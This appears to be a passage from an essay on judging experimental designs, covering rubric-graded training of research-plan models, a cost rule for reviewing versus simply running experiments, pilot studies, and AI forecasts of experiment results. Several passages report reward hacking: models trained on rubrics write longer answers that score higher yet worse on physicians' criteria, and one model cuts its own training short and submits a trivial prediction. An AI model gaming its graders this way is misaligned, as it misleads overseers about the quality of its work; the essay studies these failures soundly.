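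The stronger grader may also be wrong. In Goel and colleagues' study, Sonnet agreed with the experts' majority preference between two plans only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, while GPT-5 agreed 75% of the time. Sonnet helped to choose the stopping point by grading plans against rubrics, a different and possibly easier task, but its low agreement with experts is still a reason to doubt that step 100 was the best place to stop. A developer of the strongest available model has no stronger grader to use, and Goel and colleagues say that human experts would then have to do the checking.

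### Hidden and varied rubrics

Hiding the rubric stops an author from copying its items into the plan, but training can still favour whatever rubrics usually reward, because each score carries some information about the rubric behind it. Goel and colleagues' model never saw a rubric, but its scores still diverged from the stronger grader's. A version trained only on medical goals also scored 15% higher than the original model on machine-learning goals. It had clearly learned something general, which could be good planning, the preferences of language-model graders or both.

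A developer can also change the rubric during training so that the model can't rely on any one item. Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the rubric at each step, which reduced the decline in the stronger grader's score on science questions but didn't stop it. The score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 points with about 30% of the items left out, and 16.4 points with about half left out. The peaks were similar, at 67.5% with the full rubric and just under 70% in the other two runs, so a developer who knew when to stop would gain only a little from this method. It could help one who trained for too long.

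Randomly omitting items from a rubric can't add one that was missing. If the rubric has no item on whether the classifier measures honesty, the honesty team's circular measure will score well on every version of it.

The rubric may also contain mistakes, especially if a language model wrote it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, asked eleven models to write rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. An answer that made an unsupported claim could score at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates also depended heavily on how the researchers checked whether a claim was unsupported. A rubric for research plans could have a similar fault if it demanded a definite test of a hypothesis that the available data cannot test. An author who honestly proposed a narrower question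 would then lose points.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training, in addition to any measures taken during it. This should help with defects that the repair process can find, but the process may miss the same kinds of defects as the model that wrote the rubric.

### Length limits and critical items

The simplest way for a model to satisfy more rubric items is to write more. A word limit prevents this, but the model can still fill the space with the wrong material. In Goel and colleagues' study, the plans gained unnecessary detail late in training despite the 750-word limit.

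*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of shorter answers. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 and made its answers about four times as long. On separate criteria written by physicians, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the maximum length in training made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only to 27.1. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so the scores are estimates of how physicians would have judged the answers.

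The paper attributes much of the damage to adding up rubric items, which lets a model make up for missing a critical item by satisfying several easy ones. When the researchers grouped related items and gave credit only if an answer satisfied the whole group, the score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8, clearly better than with ordinary rubric training but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores were still added together, so training still rewarded longer answers.

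Experimental designs have critical items too. If one item in a ten-item rubric for the honesty plan covers a neutral training arm, the team can leave out that arm and still score 90% by satisfying the other nine. The experiment then couldn't separate the effect of honest content from the effect of extra training. Goel and colleagues' reward also counted every item equally, so it would have deducted only a tenth of the marks for this flaw. A funder can instead reject any plan that misses a critical item, but somebody has to know which items are critical for the question. Making every item critical would cause many false rejections.

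### Rewards tied to later results

A developer could try to avoid the grader's errors by rewarding plans for their results when run. Goel and colleagues consider this the ideal way to evaluate a plan, but impractical for most open-ended research. In their training method, the model wrote eight plans per goal, so a single pass through the machine-learning goals would have required about 55,000 experiments. At roughly three dollars each, the price of Kanke's small experiments, this would cost about $170,000, which a large AI company could afford. But nobody could run 55,000 clinical trials to train a model, and many of the early plans would be bad enough to put patients at risk needlessly.

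Rewarding designs for their experimental results can also favour the wrong ones. If the reward depended on a large, clean difference between conditions, the fertiliser trial with two soils could score higher than a sound trial. If a model were rewarded for passing a threshold it had set itself, training would favour low thresholds. Rewarding informative evidence instead would require a reviewer to judge what counts as informative, and training could then exploit that reviewer's errors.

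A better reward would depend on whether an independent team later reached the same conclusion with a stronger design. Lucky results and confounds would then be rewarded less often, although the reward might arrive years after the plan. The second team would also have to avoid the first team's mistakes. If both teams measure honesty with the same biased classifier, their results can be wrong even when they agree perfectly.

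## When running a cheap experiment beats reviewing its design

Kanke's machine-learning experiments cost about three dollars each, enough to buy a minute and a half of an expert's time at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid. When an experiment is that cheap, a manager may do better to run it without a review. The choice depends on what the run costs, how reliable the reviewer is, and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

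### The cost rule

Suppose the manager can either run a plan at once or pay for a review and run the plan only if the reviewer approves it. Seven quantities matter:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the design is flawed |
| *d* | Share of flawed designs that review stops |
| *f* | Share of sound designs that review wrongly stops |
| *R* | Cost of the review |
| *E* | Cost of running the experiment |
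| *V* | Value of a sound answer |
| *M* | Harm done by a misleading answer |

A sound experiment gains *V* − *E*, and a flawed one loses *M* + *E*. Running the plan at once is therefore worth, on average,

(1 − *p*)(*V* − *E*) − *p*(*M* + *E*).

With a review, the manager pays *R* and runs only the designs that pass, so the average value is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)(*V* − *E*) − *p*(1 − *d*)(*M* + *E*) − *R*.

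The second amount is larger than the first when

*p*·*d*·(*M* + *E*) > *R* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·(*V* − *E*).

The left side is what the review saves by stopping flawed designs. The right side is the reviewer's fee plus the value of the sound experiments that the review wrongly stops.

As an example, let 40% of designs be flawed, and let review stop 60% of the flawed designs and 10% of the sound ones.

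| Experiment | *E* | *R* | *V* | *M* | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small computer experiment | $10 | $50 | $500 | $0 | $2.40 | $79.40 | Run it |
| Large training run | $20,000 | $500 | $60,000 | $0 | $4,800 | $2,900 | Review it |
| Small experiment with a harmful wrong answer | $10 | $50 | $500 | $1,000 | $242.40 | $79.40 | Review it |

The first and third experiments cost the same to run, but people will act on the answer to the third, and a wrong answer would cost them $1,000. Review becomes worthwhile once that harm exceeds about $321. If a wrong answer does no harm, review is worthwhile only when the run costs more than about $267.

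Real running costs fall on both sides of that line, even within one field. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 machine-learning experiments that had used 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors. Experiments on making a model run faster averaged 16 processor-hours, or $32 at an assumed $2 an hour. Experiments on training a model to write code averaged 407 processor-hours, or $814.

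Automation also reduces the staff time that experiments take. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that implements AI-generated ideas, runs them and measures whether performance improves. Within ten rounds it found training methods that clearly beat the standard ones. But saving staff time does not reduce *M*, so as *E* falls, the harm of a wrong answer becomes the main reason to review.

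### The value of information

The rule applies what decision theorists call the expected value of information, which is how much better a person's best choice would be, on average, with the information than without it. This value is zero if the information could not change the choice.

In the first example, even a free review is worthless because the manager should run the design whatever the verdict. A rejected design still has a 20% chance of being sound, so running it is worth 0.2 × $490 − 0.8 × $10 = $90 on average. In the second example, running a rejected design would lose $8,000 on average, so a rejection should change the manager's mind. The reviewer rejects 30% of designs, which makes the review worth 0.3 × $8,000 = $2,400 before the fee. In the third example, running the design without review would lose $110 on average, so the manager should drop the idea if there is no review.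 With review, the average gain is $53 after the fee.

False rejections can cost more than a review saves. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt rejected about 65% of weak proposals and 25% of sound ones. At those rates, following its verdicts in the second example would save about $5,200 on flawed designs but lose $6,000 on sound ones. The manager would do better to ignore the model, even if it were free, or to have a specialist check the designs it rejected.

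*V* is a value of information, because an experiment is worth running only if its result could change a decision. Suppose adopting a new method gains a company $1,000 if the method works and loses $500 if it doesn't. If the chance that it works is 30%, the company would not adopt it without evidence. A reliable experiment would let the company adopt it only when it works, which is worth 0.3 × $1,000 = $300. If the chance is 5%, the experiment is worth only $50. If the chance is 95%, the company would adopt the method anyway, and the experiment is worth only the expected loss it avoids, 0.05 × $500 = $25. An experiment that costs $100 is therefore worth running only in the first case, where the outcome is most uncertain.

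### Flaws a run exposes and flaws it hides

The rule treats a stopped design as lost, but teams usually repair their designs. In the first example, if the team could repair every flaw the reviewer caught and still run every sound design, review would gain 0.24 × $500 = $120 for a $50 fee. But if a $10 run would have exposed the same flaw, the team could have repaired it then, and the review would have saved only $10.

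Running an experiment exposes flaws that stop the procedure from working. Broken code crashes or produces an empty file. Scores stuck at the minimum or maximum are just as obvious. If both of the honesty team's models answer honestly on all 20 prompts, the team learns within an hour that its prompts may be too gentle. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose and carry out 288 changes to small machine-learning programs. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and submitted a trivial prediction. Anyone who looked into the poor score could find the cause in the code.

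A team can detect unexpected noise only by running the same experiment more than once. Bansal and colleagues ran each change once, so they don't know how much of each measured effect was due to chance. Repeating a ten-minute experiment is usually a better use of time than having a reviewer guess how noisy it is.

Running an experiment won't expose a flaw that produces a plausible result. If ordinary training lowers deception by 10 points and honest content lowers it by another 5, the honesty team will see a 15-point fall and have no reason to suspect that ordinary training caused most of it. People also search harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. In Emerson and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found more errors in a trial report when the treatment appeared not to work.

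A model can score well and still fail in a way that is visible in its output. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a small model to pick the better of two research ideas and explain its choice. One version reached 73% accuracy, but partway through training it had stopped giving explanations. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version, with 71% accuracy, preferred ideas because they were "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the training had taught the models to reason. The researchers found the problem by reading the explanations, a check that takes little effort in almost any experiment with a language model.

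This difference between flaws changes the cost rule, because a misleading answer does harm only if the run hides the flaw behind it. Suppose the run hides half of all flaws and each hidden flaw does $2,000 of harm, which keeps the average harm per flaw at $1,000. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of the flaws a run would expose but only 30% of the hidden ones. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but the review now saves $122 instead of $242, because many of the flaws it catches are ones a $10 run would have exposed anyway. A reviewer of a cheap experiment should therefore look for confounds and measure mismatches, and leave the code and the score range to the run.

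The manager can also run the experiment first and review the design before anyone acts on the answer. In the third example, suppose that people would act on only 30% of the results, and that all the value and harm come from those. Running everything and reviewing only those designs is worth

−$10 − 0.3 × $50 + 0.6 × 0.9 × $500 − 0.4 × 0.4 × $1,000 = $85,

compared with $53 for reviewing every design beforehand. The drawback is that the reviewer may learn the result and go easier on a design that produced an exciting one. The manager can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer only the plan.

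### Pilot studies

When a full experiment is expensive, the team can run a small part of it. *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* defines a pilot study as a version of the main study "run in miniature" to test whether its parts work together. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* (Sim, 2019) lists what a pilot can measure, including how many eligible patients a clinic has, how many consent, whether they follow the treatment, and whether randomisation and blinding work. A pilot can also estimate the standard deviation of the outcome, which the team needs to calculate a sample size.

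Some teams decide in advance what the pilot has to show. The protocol for *Feasibility, Safety, and Preliminary Efficacy of Median Nerve Stimulation for Cognitive Dysfunction*, a trial in patients with brain injuries, requires that at least 60% of eligible patients enrol, that they receive 80% of their sessions, and that 80% remain after three months. Such rules seem to be rare. *Design, analysis, and reporting of pilot studies in HIV* found them in only 2% of 248 pilots. *A tutorial on pilot studies* reports that most pilots its authors reviewed for a research ethics board had no clear feasibility objectives and no criteria for success. So a pilot can need its own design review.

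Researchers also use pilots to estimate a treatment's effect, and then make the main trial large enough to detect an effect of that size, as the nerve-stimulation team plans to do. Sim advises against this, partly because pilots are too small. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* mentions a popular rule of 12 participants per group, which is based on how precisely a pilot can measure variation, not on its power to detect an effect. With 12 per group, the margin of error on an effect is about 0.8 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.3, nearly a quarter of such pilots will show an effect of at least 0.6. A team that relied on an estimate of 0.6 would recruit 44 patients per group for its main trial instead of the 175 it needs, and would have only a 29% chance of detecting the real effect.

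A pilot's effect estimate is also a poor basis for deciding whether to run the main trial. Sim cites simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which a team ran the main trial if the pilot's estimate exceeded 0.25, the smallest effect that would matter to patients.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Pilots that led to a main trial | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | Stop |
| 0.20 | 43% | Stop |
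| 0.50 | 81% | Go ahead |
| 0.80 | 97% | Go ahead |

If a team uses the same pilot estimate to decide whether to go ahead and to set the sample size, the estimate in the sample-size formula is more likely to be too high, because the team goes ahead only after an encouraging pilot. Sim also objects that even a perfect estimate would show only what effect a trial is likely to find, while patients and doctors have to decide what effect is worth finding.

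The standard deviation from a small pilot is also imprecise. With 12 patients per group, the true value could be about 40% higher than the estimate, which would double the required sample. This error is easier to manage, because the team can add a safety margin and revise the sample size as data come in. A larger pilot gives better estimates but uses more patients, so *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* chooses the pilot size that minimises the total number of patients across the pilot and the main trial.

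Pilots can also mislead because their conditions are unusually favourable. *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases* warns about pilots in which highly skilled people deliver the treatment, participants get extensive support, or the follow-up is short. If the larger trial drops these features, the treatment may fail. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* compared 47 pilots with the larger trials that followed them. On average, the effect shrank by 0.38 standard deviations when the larger trial had removed such a feature, and by 0.24 when neither study had one. Selection is a likely reason for the second drop, since researchers are more likely to follow up a pilot that happened to go well.

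### Starting a run and stopping it early

Machine-learning researchers can also run only part of an experiment, stopping it early if it looks unpromising. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the settings and the first 20% of each of 682 training runs and asked them to forecast the rest.

They then applied these forecasts to ten groups of pretraining runs, each varying settings such as the learning rate. In each group, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run to continue. On average, the gap between the chosen run's result and the best result was within 1% of the group's range, and the procedure used about a third of the compute needed to finish every run. Keeping the run that was ahead at the 20% mark worked less well, because some changes take effect only later. In a separate test of one such change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the better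 run in all 36 pairs from a description of the change, while the early leader won only 46% of the time.

The forecasts brought no such benefit for fine-tuning, or for reinforcement learning, whose reward curves are noisy. They were also poor at predicting which runs would fail outright. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor detected 41% of the failures. In the cost rule, early stopping reduces *E* for designs that are visibly going badly, but it doesn't help with a confounded experiment, whose curve can look excellent throughout.

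### Predicting the result without running anything

A good enough forecast would make some experiments unnecessary. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such forecasts in AI research before 2026, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked language models which idea had done better on most of the tests the source paper reported. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs, with access to earlier papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 was right on about 51%.

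Human experts also judged 45 pairs about language models, with five experts to a pair, and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than tossing a coin, while the trained model was right on 64.4%. The gap is only seven pairs, so its true size is uncertain. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact would have given 60%. The model was also right on 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about 8% of the time.

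Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for an untrained GPT-5. In both studies a model had to give the same answer with the two ideas in either order, so random guesses would score only 25%. On subjects other than language, the best version of the small model fell to 49% and GPT-5 to 46%. Leaderboard pairs can also combine ideas from different papers, so one idea may have won because its inventors used a larger model or tuned it more carefully. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing ideas only within a paper. A model trained on leaderboard results may learn to predict these differences in model size and tuning, but the small model evidently learned more than that, because another version of it scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs.

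Even modestly accurate predictions help if an experiment is slow to run. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked models to choose the better of two machine-learning programs, some of which could take up to nine hours to run. The best model was right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. The researchers then built an agent that wrote many programs, discarded those it predicted would be weaker, and ran the rest. It reached good solutions six times as fast as an agent that ran everything, and its final results were 6% better. The model was much less reliable at picking the single best program from a longer list, succeeding 31% of the time.

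The most recent study of this kind used stronger models and asked for numbers. Bansal and colleagues had five models predict the new score after each of their proposed changes. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). If gains follow a normal distribution, the idea that a model ranks first has on average a share

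√*R*²

of the gain of the best available idea, with both measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 this is 70%. With 100 ideas to choose from, the best would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and Opus 5.5's favourite about 1.8. That is a large improvement on choosing at random, but every run in this study took at most 15 minutes. A manager with an afternoon free could run the ten highest-ranked ideas and would not need to trust the forecast.

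Even the best model got some predictions wrong. In a task to identify dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it predicted would make the program worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. A reviewer who stopped experiments that seemed unlikely to work would have stopped this one.

Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments improved predictions more than a better model did. They scored how well a model's ranking of proposed changes matched the real ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. Across five kinds of experiment, records from the same set-up raised Claude Opus 5's average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a comparison of 13 models on one set-up, the weakest model with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). The cost rule therefore leaves out another reason to run cheap experiments. Each run adds a record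 that can improve the choice of later experiments, even if the run gives a poor answer to its own question.

Records of experiments run in other settings need more care. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would help a model called Nanochat because similar changes had helped other models, but the variant made Nanochat worse. Nanochat already used Muon, so the same words in the proposal described a different change from the one tested on the other models.

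Forecasts are worse outside computing. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models scored around 20% in either case. The experts' self-knowledge is more useful for deciding what to run than a few extra points of accuracy, because it identifies the experiments that can be skipped.

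An earlier study, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), reported much better forecasts about people. Its method predicted the results of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy, but did poorly on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known publications, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. Sehwag and colleagues avoided this problem by using only studies published after March 2025.

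### Ideas rated before and after the experiment

Reviewers who rate an untested idea are also making a forecast, and one experiment compared such ratings with ratings of the finished work. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. An earlier group had rated the same ideas before they were carried out.

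| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Before the experiment | After the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ideas. Their ratings then fell significantly more and ended up lower, although with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. Ratings from before an experiment mostly only weakly predicted the same idea's ratings afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

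Scores fell partly because reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could see that it hadn't. Even a sound experiment would lose marks if its result was disappointing. But the second group also criticised the experiments themselves for missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual measures and high computing requirements, which the first group had almost entirely overlooked. A careful reader could have found some of these problems in the plan. The first group may have missed them because the ratings common to both rounds covered novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not soundness.

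Carrying out the ideas also introduced a new flaw. Six of the AI ideas called for people to judge the results, but the researchers replaced the human judges with language models to save time and money. A reviewer of one project, on adapting answers to different cultures, could not tell whether the answers had improved or the AI judge was responding to something else. Leaving out the six projects did not change the overall findings.

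The study used an AI model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas, but its cost figures will stay useful longer. Each researcher earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project, and a review of the finished paper cost $50. At those prices, an hour spent checking the comparisons and measures beforehand would be cheap, even if the reviewer couldn't predict whether the method would work.

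### When running first is not an option

The rule assumes that the person who decides to run the experiment also bears the consequences if it fails, and can try again. In research with human participants, the participants bear some of those consequences, and they have not agreed to be used just to find out whether the design works. *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* notes that researchers generally consider small, underpowered clinical trials unethical, and that calling one a pilot does not justify it. It recommends telling participants that they are in a pilot and that a larger study may never follow. Ethics boards review pilots as well as full trials, so a team cannot avoid advance review by starting small.

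Hazardous or irreversible work breaks another of the rule's assumptions, that the team can still prevent harm by checking the design after the run. This holds for *M*, the harm done when somebody believes a misleading answer. But if the experiment releases a modified insect into the wild or tests a pathogen's ability to spread, the run itself can do damage that a correct answer would not undo. That harm belongs in *E*, where it can be large enough to justify several independent reviews of an experiment that costs very little money.

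Some data can be collected only once. Sehwag and colleagues mention time at particle accelerators and space on satellites, which researchers have to allocate before they know what they will find. A survey of people's habits before a new law takes effect can't be repeated afterwards. A machine-learning team's hidden test set no longer provides an independent test once the team has seen its scores and adjusted the model. In each case, the team can run an inexpensive rehearsal on spare equipment, invented data or a few volunteers to expose broken code and unusable scales. Before collecting the real data, it still needs reviewers to look for the flaws that a rehearsal would hide.
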